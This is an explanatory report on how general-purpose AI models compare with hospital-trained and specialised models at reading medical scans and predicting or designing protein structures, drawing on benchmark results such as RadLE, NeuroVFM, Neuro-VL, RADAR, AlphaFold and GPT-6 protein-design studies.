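Many of GPT-5's mistakes began with misreading the image. One case showed a ureterocele, a ballooning at the lower end of the tube that drains the kidney. GPT-5 missed it, reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed an inherited kidney disease. It also tended to attribute unusual chest images to pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Datta and colleagues suspect this is because public datasets contain so many examples of those conditions.

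Giving GPT-5 more inference compute barely improved its score. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the average time per case from 10 to 66 seconds, but the score only rose from 25 to 26 per cent. That makes sense if the errors come from perception, because reasoning for longer about a misread image is unlikely to correct the misreading.

In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave Google's newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, the same 50 cases and the same prompt. It scored 51 per cent through its web interface. With its reasoning set to high, it averaged 57 per cent over three runs, which ranged from 52 to 60 per cent. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 29 per cent in August. The test is small, but a difference of more than 20 points is unlikely to be chance.

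This large gain in three months came from replacing the model rather than from finding a new use for the old one. If no newer models had followed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best score would have stayed near 30 per cent, at least with the methods the team tried.

Gemini 3 Pro may not have overtaken the trainees. In the original paper's breakdown by type of scan, the trainees averaged 57 per cent on CT, 58 per cent on MRI and 53 per cent on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, those scores average 56 per cent, not the reported 45, so one of the figures must be wrong. If 56 per cent is correct, Gemini 3 Pro was roughly level with the trainees at best. Either way, it was far behind the radiologists.

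The lack of a patient history probably doesn't explain the models' low scores, though it may have made the test harder. In *VLMs Lag Behind Neuroradiologists*, the readers got a short clinical presentation with selected images. Neuroradiologists ranked the right diagnosis first in 86.2 per cent of cases. The best model, the older Gemini 2.0, ranked it first in 35 per cent and in its top three in 52 per cent.

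### Scoring confidence as well as accuracy

A wrong diagnosis does more harm when the scan's reader sounds sure of it. The same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, therefore changed the scoring for RadLE 2.0, a mid-2026 test of 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each reader rates its confidence in an answer from 0 to 4. A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

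Suppose an answer puts s points at stake and has a probability p of being right. Its expected score is

p · s − (1 − p) · s = s(2p − 1)

which is positive only if p is above one half. A reader who is more likely to be wrong than right should say "I don't know".

The maximum score is 2,000 points, or ten per case. Two readers who each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases correctly have the same raw accuracy but can score differently. If one answers every case with full confidence, they gain 1,200 points and lose 800, for a total of 400. If the other is equally confident about the 120 but admits to not knowing the remaining 80, they score 1,200.

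On the confidence score, the radiologists earned 988.7 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, earned 758. The gap was much smaller on raw accuracy, because that measure doesn't penalize confident mistakes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among the models on raw accuracy and nearly matched the radiologists. Raw accuracy may be good enough for judging a tool that suggests diagnoses for a radiologist to check, but the confidence score is more relevant to patients who consult a chatbot on their own. The radiologists earned less than half of the available points, so these were again very hard cases, and the scores are weak evidence about routine work.

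Developers might recover some of the lost points without training a new model. The researchers told The Decoder that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. One way would be a scaffold that runs a model several times on each scan and withholds the answer when the runs disagree. The Decoder reports no test of this, but GPT-5's runs on the first RadLE disagreed often enough that such a scaffold would have withheld some answers.

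Models built for medicine did worse than the leading general-purpose ones. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The results below suggest that how well a model reads scans depends more on the source of its training data than on whether it is labelled "medical".

### Learning from unlabelled brain scans

Hospitals hold millions of scans that have never been on the public internet. Brain scans are especially scarce online, partly because a head scan can reveal the patient's face. A group at the University of Michigan argues that this scarcity limits what general-purpose models can learn about the brain. The group has trained two models on the archive of the university's health system.

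*Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroVFM, the older of the two models. It learned from 5.24 million three-dimensional CT and MRI scans from 566,915 examinations over about 20 years. The team used self-supervised training, which takes the right answers from the data itself, so nobody has to label the scans. Language models learn the same way when they predict the next token of a text.

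NeuroVFM learns by predicting hidden parts of a scan. A program cuts the scan into small blocks and hides about 85 per cent of them. In half of the exercises, the model is given mostly outer regions, such as the face and scalp, and must predict deeper structures, such as the brainstem. In the other half, it predicts outer regions from deeper ones. To do this well, it has to learn where structures normally lie and how disease changes them.

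The model doesn't have to predict every point of the hidden image, much of which is noise. It predicts a summary of each hidden block, in the form of a list of numbers, and a second network called the teacher supplies the target. The teacher sees the hidden blocks, and training reduces

L = average over hidden blocks of d(predicted summary, teacher's summary)

where d measures the distance between the two lists. If training could adjust both networks freely, they might settle on giving the same summary to every block, which would make L zero and teach the model nothing. Training therefore adjusts only the model directly. The teacher follows slowly, as a running average of the model's own parameters:

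teacher ← m · teacher + (1 − m) · model

with m a little below 1.

The researchers still needed labels to turn these summaries into diagnoses. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to produce them from the radiologists' reports that accompanied the scans. This took much less manual labeling than Google's retina study, which had needed roughly 530,000 gradings by doctors. The researchers also successfully used a general-purpose model without changing it, though for reading text rather than images.

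The team then tested NeuroVFM on every patient who had a head or neck scan at Michigan over one year, more than 50,000 scans. Its average AUC was about 0.93 across 82 diagnoses on CT and 74 on MRI. The researchers also froze NeuroVFM and two models trained on public data, Meta's DINOv3 and the medical model BiomedCLIP, and trained the same kind of classifier on top of each. NeuroVFM did better than both. This is stronger evidence for the value of hospital data than a comparison between chatbots, because all the classifiers learned from the same labelled scans. But the underlying models also differed in design, so the data may not explain all of NeuroVFM's advantage.

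To compare NeuroVFM with chatbots, the team connected the frozen model to Qwen3, an open language model, and trained the combination to write a scan's main findings. On 300 scans, it got about 10 per cent of key findings wrong, compared with about 20 per cent for GPT-5. It also sorted scans into urgent, routine and unremarkable more accurately than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three experts who did not know which model had written which report preferred NeuroVFM's to GPT-5's by more than two to one. Its error rate is still too high for a hospital to let the software sort scans unsupervised.

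GPT-5 was about three months old when Kondepudi and colleagues first released these results, but nearly a year old when *Nature Medicine* published them in July 2026. Sidharthan (2026), in *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans*, reports that the researchers also accept that NeuroVFM needs testing at other health systems.

### Neuro-VL and a newer opponent

*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Michigan group's next model, Neuro-VL, which can hold a conversation about a scan. The group built it from 961,683 examinations, using about 95 per cent of them for training. Its image network compares information within slices, then within whole scans, then across the examination. The group trained this network to match scans with summaries of their reports. They then connected it to Qwen3-8B, a language model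 with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the whole system on questions and answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had written from the reports.

Neuro-VL therefore contains an existing language model and learned from the output of another, and only its knowledge of scans had to be built from scratch. The fine-tuning also took little compute compared with training the largest models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. One pass through Neuro-VL's 3.6 billion tokens of questions, answers and image data would then take about 1.7×10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. This figure excludes the training of the image network and the original pretraining of Qwen3-8B, which someone else had already done.

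Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL on nearly 32,000 questions about where an abnormality lay, what it looked like and what disease it showed. The scans came from Michigan and from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries. Neuro-VL did better than GPT-5.4 on 16 of the 17 combinations of task and dataset. Its average lead was 15.9 percentage points over GPT-5.4, 16.9 over Google's open model Gemma 4, and 23.0 over NeuroVFM.

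Neuro-VL's lead over GPT-5.4 varied across tests. On children's scans, Neuro-VL answered 89.2 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 61.8 per cent. On describing what had changed between two scans of the same patient, Neuro-VL scored 87.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent. An automated judge preferred Neuro-VL's reports on single examinations 2.4 times as often as GPT-5.4's, but only 1.4 times as often for reports that compared two examinations.

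GPT-5.4 was also easy to mislead. On 320 normal scans, it avoided inventing a serious disease 87.7 per cent of the time when the question was neutral, but only 51.4 per cent of the time when the question assumed a disease in a particular place. Neuro-VL stayed above 95 per cent throughout. The team had trained it on examples that corrected false assumptions, so some of this advantage comes from that training rather than the size of the archive.

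The comparison probably favours Neuro-VL somewhat. GPT-5 models generated many of the test questions from radiologists' reports, in much the same way as the training questions, so Neuro-VL had trained on similar material. It also led on public datasets whose answers came from existing labels, which suggests that familiarity with the format doesn't fully explain its lead. GPT-5.4 ran at medium reasoning effort and was about eight months old when the paper appeared. By then, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had been tested in RadLE 2.0.

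Zhao and colleagues compare Neuro-VL with other models, not with radiologists, and a study of doctors using it is still under way. A hospital therefore can't tell from Neuro-VL's lead over GPT-5.4 whether the model reads scans as well as the staff do.

### One model for 146 abdominal findings

The best comparison between a hospital-trained model and radiologists comes from China. DAMO RADAR, developed by Alibaba's research academy and a Zhejiang University hospital, looks for 146 findings in 18 abdominal structures. *RADAR*, the developers' summary, reports that the model was trained on more than 400,000 CT examinations and 15 million image-text pairs, with no manual labels. The model first locates each organ and then links it to what the radiologist's report said about that organ. A small pancreatic tumour would otherwise be hard to pick out among hundreds of slices of mostly healthy tissue.

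澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study in *Science*, reports that RADAR achieved an average AUC of 0.913 on nearly 40,000 routine examinations. The researchers also had 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read scans of 300 patients. RADAR's average performance was better than 23 of the radiologists' and slightly worse than that of the other three, who were all senior. With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10 per cent and their reading time per case fell by 30.7 per cent.

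As in most of the earlier comparisons, the radiologists worked without the medical histories and laboratory results they would normally have. Fifteen of the 26 were junior and 11 were senior, so "better than 23 of 26" is also a less demanding standard than it may sound. The developers say RADAR is for research only and needs studies on new patients before hospitals use it, according to Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans*.

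RADAR covers a wider range of findings than older scan-reading models. Alibaba's researchers told 澎湃新闻 that a model for a single disease usually took about two years to train and could not be used for any other. RADAR, trained on one archive of scans and their existing reports, covers 146 findings. Merlin, trained on abdominal scans at Stanford, is also a broad model. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports that Merlin outperformed several specialised tools at the tasks they were built for.

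The published summaries of RADAR mention no test against a general-purpose model. The three main hospital-trained models have therefore faced quite different opponents.

| Model | Training data | General-purpose models compared | Doctors' part in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million brain scans | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025 | Three experts judged the reports |
| Neuro-VL | About 9.7 million brain scans, less those held back for testing | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and Gemma 4 | None read the scans in competition |
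| DAMO RADAR | More than 400,000 abdominal examinations | None reported | 26 radiologists read the same scans |

### Why medical text gives the opposite result

General-purpose models do much better when the medical task involves text. Seah's *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* describes a *Nature Medicine* paper in which general-purpose models outperformed two specialised clinical AI tools on several medical benchmarks. Seah thinks the conclusion that general models beat medical ones is too broad, particularly in radiology. He is a neuroradiologist and an executive at Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

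OpenEvidence, which makes a clinical question-answering tool, has also disputed the result. It objects to the scoring and has raised the possibility that the general-purpose models were trained on the test questions. If they were, the study exaggerates how well they would answer a new question from a doctor. However, Datta and colleagues cite other work consistent with the study, in which GPT-5 outperformed not-yet-qualified medical experts by 24 per cent on tests of medical reasoning.

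The difference most likely comes from the data available to train each kind of model. Many medical textbooks, journal articles and exam questions are public, so a general-purpose model learns a great deal of medicine during pretraining, and a specialised tool can add only a little to that. Hospital scans are mostly private, so a model may have learned everything in textbooks about brain tumours but been trained on few complete examinations of patients who had them.

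This would also explain why the medical models in RadLE 2.0 did badly. Zhao and colleagues tested three other medical models, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and all did worse than the general-purpose Gemma 4. Neuro-VL's language model has only 8 billion parameters, so small size alone can't be the reason. Neuro-VL had a hospital's archive, which a medical model trained on public material lacks. This explanation fits most of the results, but it remains an inference because nobody has yet trained the same model with and without such an archive while keeping everything else equal.

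### Would newer general-purpose models catch up?

The rival explanation is that the general-purpose models in these tests were too old, and some evidence supports it. Gemini 3 Pro scored more than 20 points above its predecessor on RadLE within three months. The Neuro-VL results support the explanation more directly. Neuro-VL led NeuroVFM by 23.0 points and GPT-5.4 by 15.9, so GPT-5.4 was about 7 points ahead of NeuroVFM, which had beaten GPT-5 a few months earlier.

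That reversal is less clear than it looks because NeuroVFM writes findings but cannot answer questions. In the comparison, GPT-5.4 answered the questions using only NeuroVFM's findings, so any detail they omitted was lost. Still, a hospital that chose NeuroVFM over a chatbot in late 2025 would have had reason to test both again by spring 2026.

Other results count against a quick catch-up. GPT-5.4 was well behind Neuro-VL despite being newer than GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy in RadLE 2.0, though it was older than several of its competitors. Some of those competitors may have lost accuracy by declining cases, but there is no sign of another jump like the one in November 2025. RadLE also uses single images with a clear diagnosis, like the teaching cases in journals and textbooks. A general-purpose model could become good at those from public material and remain poor at working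 through hundreds of slices from an ordinary examination. None of these studies tests current general-purpose models, hospital-trained models and radiologists on the same full examinations, which would help settle the matter.

If better scan reading depends on newer general-purpose models, a halt in the growth of training compute would remove the main source of improvement. The one large gain on RadLE came from a new model, and longer reasoning by an old one added almost nothing. A halt would affect hospital-trained models much less, because they need little compute and can build on existing language models.

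Hospital-trained models would run into a different limit, the supply of data. Kondepudi and colleagues found that accuracy on a diagnosis rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of positive examples, with no levelling off. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes about ten times as many cases. Michigan's archive already goes back to 1995, so the group can't get that many by waiting. It would have to pool scans with other hospitals, which raises the same privacy concerns that kept those scans off the internet.

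## Protein structure prediction

The success of specialised models is clearer in protein structure prediction than in reading medical scans, where their performance relative to doctors is only partly settled. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a network trained only to predict protein structures, predicted most of the shapes in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Biologists have since found many new uses for this and similar networks. The field therefore offers evidence on both what a specialised model can achieve with modest compute and how useful a model can be for new tasks once trained.

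### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds inside a cell into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, and databases held billions of sequences by 2021. Measuring the shape is much harder. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that it takes months to years for a single protein, and that around 100,000 unique proteins had known structures. Structure prediction means calculating the shape from the sequence alone.

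Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers find structures that laboratories have not yet made public and give contestants only the sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. Because nobody can have trained on the answers, CASP is a stricter test than most AI benchmarks. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement until 2016, when methods still could not predict difficult proteins, then large gains from deep learning in 2018 and especially 2020.

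CASP's usual score is the global distance test, or GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as they can. They then find the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of its measured position, and average the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A prediction with 40 per cent of its amino acids within 1 Å, 60 per cent within 2 Å, 80 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 70.

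AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, the 2020 contest, by a wide margin. It scored 244.0 to the second team's 92.1 on a ranking that adds up a GDT-based score over the targets, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å across 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. That measure excludes the worst-placed 5 per cent of each domain. The team later tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 whole proteins whose structures had appeared after the training data ended and which had no close relative in that data. The median error was 1.46 Å, so its accuracy extended beyond the contest targets.

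All these tests compare predictions with laboratory measurements, whereas the retina and chest X-ray studies used expert opinions. No expert can work out a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, so AlphaFold 2 did a job that otherwise takes months in a laboratory.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

Standard programs first search a database for related sequences from other organisms and line them up, one row per sequence, in a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment contains clues to the shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. If one becomes bulkier, its neighbour may have to become smaller for the protein to keep working. The program also looks up the structures of a few similar proteins, if any exist.

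Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little beyond about 100. They had built one of the databases it searches, which contains 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. Removing this database lowered accuracy on the CASP14 proteins by only 0.4 GDT points, and removing another large database lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, mostly because a few proteins then had too few related sequences.

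The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One is the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, describing how the two relate in space. In each of 48 successive blocks, the network uses each table to update the other. Joint mutations in the alignment change the pair entries, which in turn change how much weight the network gives to different parts of the alignment.

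The pair table has to describe a single object in space, which limits what it can contain. For any three amino acids i, j and k, the distances d must satisfy

d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k)

The Evoformer updates the entry for each pair of residues using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that the pair belongs to. This makes it easier to learn distances that are consistent with the triangle inequality, although the design doesn't enforce the inequality.

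The next part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them over several rounds. The chain can break during these rounds, which lets the module correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. The module then adds the side chains and estimates how reliable each amino acid's position is.

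During training, the error is measured from the viewpoint of every amino acid in turn. In simplified form, training reduces

L = average over k and i of min(‖xᵢ − tᵢ‖ₖ, c)

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i and tᵢ is its true position, after lining up the two structures on amino acid k. The cap c keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the measure. The measure also penalises a structure that is a mirror image of the true one, even if the distances between its atoms are roughly right.

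AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back into the same network and repeats the process, a step called recycling. To see how the predicted structure changed along the way, the researchers froze the network and trained a separate structure module for each block, which gave them 192 intermediate structures over four passes. Easy proteins reached their final shape within the first few blocks. A difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 went through several arrangements and needed nearly all the blocks.

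Finally, the team used the network's own predictions as extra training data. They trained a first version on measured structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of the examples from these predictions and the rest from measured structures. To stop the new network from copying the old one, they gave it less information about each protein. The extra data considerably improved accuracy without any new laboratory work.

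### Modest compute and decades of measurements

Training AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Lohn and Musser estimate that it cost tens of thousands of dollars, between 1 and 6 per cent of their $1.65 million estimate for GPT-3. The ratio of compute should be similar if a dollar bought about the same amount in both cases. The full project used more compute, because the team trained a preliminary network and five final ones, and presumably ran many experiments that failed. But even six runs at the top of that range would have used about a third of GPT-3's compute and a tiny fraction of GPT-4's.

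Producing the data took far more work than the computing. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories around the world have contributed to for decades. At six months each, 100,000 structures represent 50,000 years of laboratory work. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) credits this work and the statistical methods that biologists gradually developed, as well as DeepMind's neural network.

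AlphaFold 2 is a domain-specific model with a new design, and none of its parameters came from an earlier general-purpose model. The team did borrow ideas, including attention (the mechanism by which language models weigh parts of a text against one another) and training a model on its own predictions. The researchers removed components one at a time and found that many of them contributed to the model's accuracy, so no single borrowed idea explains it.

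AlphaFold 2 is therefore good evidence that a field can advance a long way without record compute, but not that it can do so by reusing existing models. A halt in the growth of training compute would not have prevented it. It also needed conditions that few other fields have: a large public archive of known protein structures, billions of related sequences produced by evolution, and a regular blind test.

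### Putting trained predictors to new uses

The simplest way to reuse AlphaFold 2 was to run it unchanged on far more proteins. After decades of effort, laboratories had measured the positions of 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) extended coverage to almost all human proteins. DeepMind's free database later grew to more than 200 million predictions. A protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on a single GPU, so 200 million of that length would take roughly 380 GPU-years. One training run took less than four core-years on a different type of chip, so running AlphaFold 2 has probably used much more computing power than training it did.

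Proteins often work in groups called complexes. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that in 2026 a collaboration that includes Google DeepMind and Nvidia added almost two million high-confidence predictions of complexes to the database. The project needed more computing power and a faster program for finding related sequences. Work like this gives biologists more predictions without improving the individual ones.

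A scaffold can improve an existing model's predictions. *AF3Complex yields improved structural predictions of protein complexes* tests a program built around AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on nine complexes from that year's structure prediction contest. The program produced a better structure than any fully automated entry for two of the nine, and ranked in the top eight for six of the other seven. However, the measured structures were already public when the program was tested, so the test was not blind.

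Researchers at Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin built EnsembleFold to run several existing prediction engines in parallel and choose among their answers. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that it placed first in several categories of the blind competition CASP17 in November 2026, including single proteins and immune complexes. Their information comes from the supercomputer centre and includes no scores, so it isn't clear how much better the combination did than its best single engine.

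Trained predictors can also help with the reverse problem of finding a sequence that folds into a useful shape. Much of this work concerns binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule that helps cancer cells evade the immune system. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained a protein language model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. It built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, from ESMC's representations, then used the predictor to search for binders to five targets. It reports that the search took days and that laboratory tests confirmed high-affinity binders.

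General-purpose models now also use specialised models as tools. In August 2026, Anthropic and Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company, had Claude design proteins using existing specialist programs. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs (26.8 per cent) bound their targets, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Against the target TREM2, 80 per cent of the designs worked, compared with 38.3 per cent in an earlier Adaptyv competition. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* that the results are self-reported.

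Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude got its results by coordinating models that protein designers already use every day, and that it had not learned protein physics. It worked from a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to run such a project. That argument seems right, and it makes the project one of the clearest examples of progress from existing models. However, the run used 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Horsman guesses that laboratory tests added at least $100,000 to the cost. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 34,000 core-hours on much older and slower chips, so this project probably used more computing power than that training run.

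OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a more direct kind of transfer. GPT-4b micro, a model for protein engineering, started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o. Researchers used it to redesign the Yamanaka factors, proteins that turn ordinary cells back into something like stem cells, and the new versions converted more cells. To learn how much the GPT-4o starting point contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, as Raghu and colleagues did for medical images.

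### General-purpose models as protein designers

Google now seems to expect more from general-purpose models than from successors to AlphaFold. It broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. Some members moved to Gemini projects, and others went to the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs or left for Anthropic.

The best evidence for that bet came from a competitor, OpenAI. In November 2026, its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models could design proteins using only reasoning and code, without calling specialised biology models to generate the designs. OpenAI's partner Onava tested designs from GPT-6.2 in the laboratory. The figures in the table come from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), and the second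 row is the sum of four separate results.

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New shapes for binders to five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for binders of a given shape | 296 | 123 (42%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

Designs succeeded much more often when the model kept most of a working molecule than when it had to invent a shape. Even in the first row, GPT-6.2 did only part of the work, because a specialised model wrote the sequences for its shapes and others helped choose which to make. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, though the figures depend on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing.

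In computational tests, OpenAI's unreleased research model did better than some specialised models. On MotifBench, which asks for a protein built around a given fragment, 43.7 per cent of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on computational measures of binder design. However, GPT-6.2 predicted how a small molecule fits into a protein with about 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for a specialised program, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The study is a preprint, and every figure comes from OpenAI.

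General-purpose models remain far behind specialized ones at the original problem of predicting a complete structure from a sequence. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives average TM-scores, which measure how closely two structures match on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and the unreleased model 0.38, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. All of the improvement among the general-purpose models came from replacing one model with the next, as it did when they read X-rays.

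*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports a similar gap for a wider group of models. Twelve agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic predicted structures from CASP16, the 2024 contest, without using other neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. The agents approached AlphaFold 3's scores when they could copy from the structure of a closely related protein, but scored less than half as high when a search found no such structure.

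*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) examines where general-purpose models get their knowledge of proteins. Tu tested 22 models on 668 little-studied proteins from bacteria and similar organisms. He gave each model the start of a protein and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled. Fable 5.2 was right 54 per cent of the time on real proteins and 9 per cent on shuffled ones. The GPT and Gemini models did barely better on real proteins than on shuffled ones.

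Tu infers that Anthropic trained its latest models on protein databases. The Claude models did better on larger families of proteins, as a model trained on sequences would, and this held even for families that no scientific paper discusses. They also predicted proteins that first became public in August 2026, so they had not simply memorised the answers. If he is right, Claude's skill with sequences came from adding specialist data to a general-purpose model's training and owes little to transfer from ordinary text.

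Tu found no sign of the same training in GPT-6.2, so its design ability may come from general knowledge of geometry, chemistry and programming, as OpenAI suggests. But his test covers only sequences, and a model could learn from files of protein structures without doing better on the test. OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used, and HeadTopics reports that this makes it hard for outside scientists to tell memory from new ability.

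Training a language model on protein data can also damage its other abilities. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected a general language model to an existing structure predictor and trained it on proteins. The language model's accuracy on 350 questions from a general knowledge test fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent. A larger model or a better mixture of training data might avoid most of that loss, but a developer that could not train larger models would have fewer ways to do so.

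### Whether larger protein models work better

Among AI models for biology, one would most expect protein language models to improve with scale as text models do. Both learn by predicting hidden or upcoming parts of a sequence, which in proteins are amino acids, and protein models have billions of sequences to learn from.

On that basic task, size does seem to help. Tu ran his test on several of these models and measured how many points better they did on real proteins than on shuffled ones. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of ProtGPT3 did 11.6 points better, and the 10-billion-parameter version did 27.7 points better. But ProGen3, with only 3 billion parameters, did 32.5 points better, so differences in data and training can evidently outweigh a threefold difference in size.

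Biologists usually want to know things like which mutations will make an enzyme work better, and rarely need to guess the next amino acid. *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) tests a program that proposes mutations and uses a protein language model, ESM2, to guide the search. The paper compares versions of ESM2 with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Without further training, larger versions gave better results on most of the proteins.

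The team then fine-tuned a version with 35 million parameters on relatives of the protein it was trying to improve. This small model did better on most tasks than the unadapted model with 15 billion parameters, which was more than 400 times its size. The large model matched it on only three. Once the models were fine-tuned, size made little difference, as had been the case for retinal images.

Other evidence is mixed. In *ProtLingo* (2026), a comparison of models that predict the effects of mutations, larger models generally score highest. The company that developed PoET-2 claims in *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* that the model, with 182 million parameters, outperforms models many times larger, but the company is describing its own product. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis of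 language models in general, in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39 per cent of 46 tasks. It also reports finding no comprehensive study of how the amount of data affects protein models' predictions about mutations.

A biologist studying a particular protein can therefore often get more from fine-tuning an existing small model than from waiting for a larger one. Larger models matter more when few related sequences are available for fine-tuning, or when one model has to work for every protein.

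Several newer systems now seem to predict structures better than AlphaFold 3. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that the company's own tests confirmed such claims from the developers of ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE. The company was sceptical at first because similar claims had often failed independent testing. It isn't clear how much of the lead comes from larger models and how much from better data or design.

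### What remains difficult

Progress on the original problem has slowed mainly because there is little left to gain. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls predicting a single domain's fold "nearly solved", since at least one contestant got the fold right for every target in 2024. The slowdown on harder problems is less reassuring. The organisers' page for the next contest, CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), describes big jumps for single proteins in 2020 and for complexes in 2022, but says the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau".

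Many of the remaining problems involve weak evolutionary clues. Viral proteins may have few known relatives, and some points of contact between proteins evolved too recently to leave a pattern of joint mutations. Complexes of an antibody and its target were a major area of failure in 2024, probably for a similar reason, since the body makes new antibodies within weeks. These failures matter for medicine because many drugs are antibodies. Biohub claims that ESMFold2 leads on standard tests of these complexes, and EnsembleFold ranked first at predicting them at CASP17, but a model can rank first without being accurate enough to use.

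The structure of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes, is even harder to predict. In CASP, deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA and DNA, and both kinds of method failed badly when no similar structure was known. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* reports that predictions are reliable for short local helices but speculative for assemblies of several molecules. Laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so AlphaFold's method has less data to learn from.

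Most proteins also move, and many must change shape to function. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is usually a single static structure. For its 2026 contest, CASP expanded the category in which contestants predict a set of shapes for one molecule. Training a network to do this well would require measurements of proteins in motion, and no archive of those is comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

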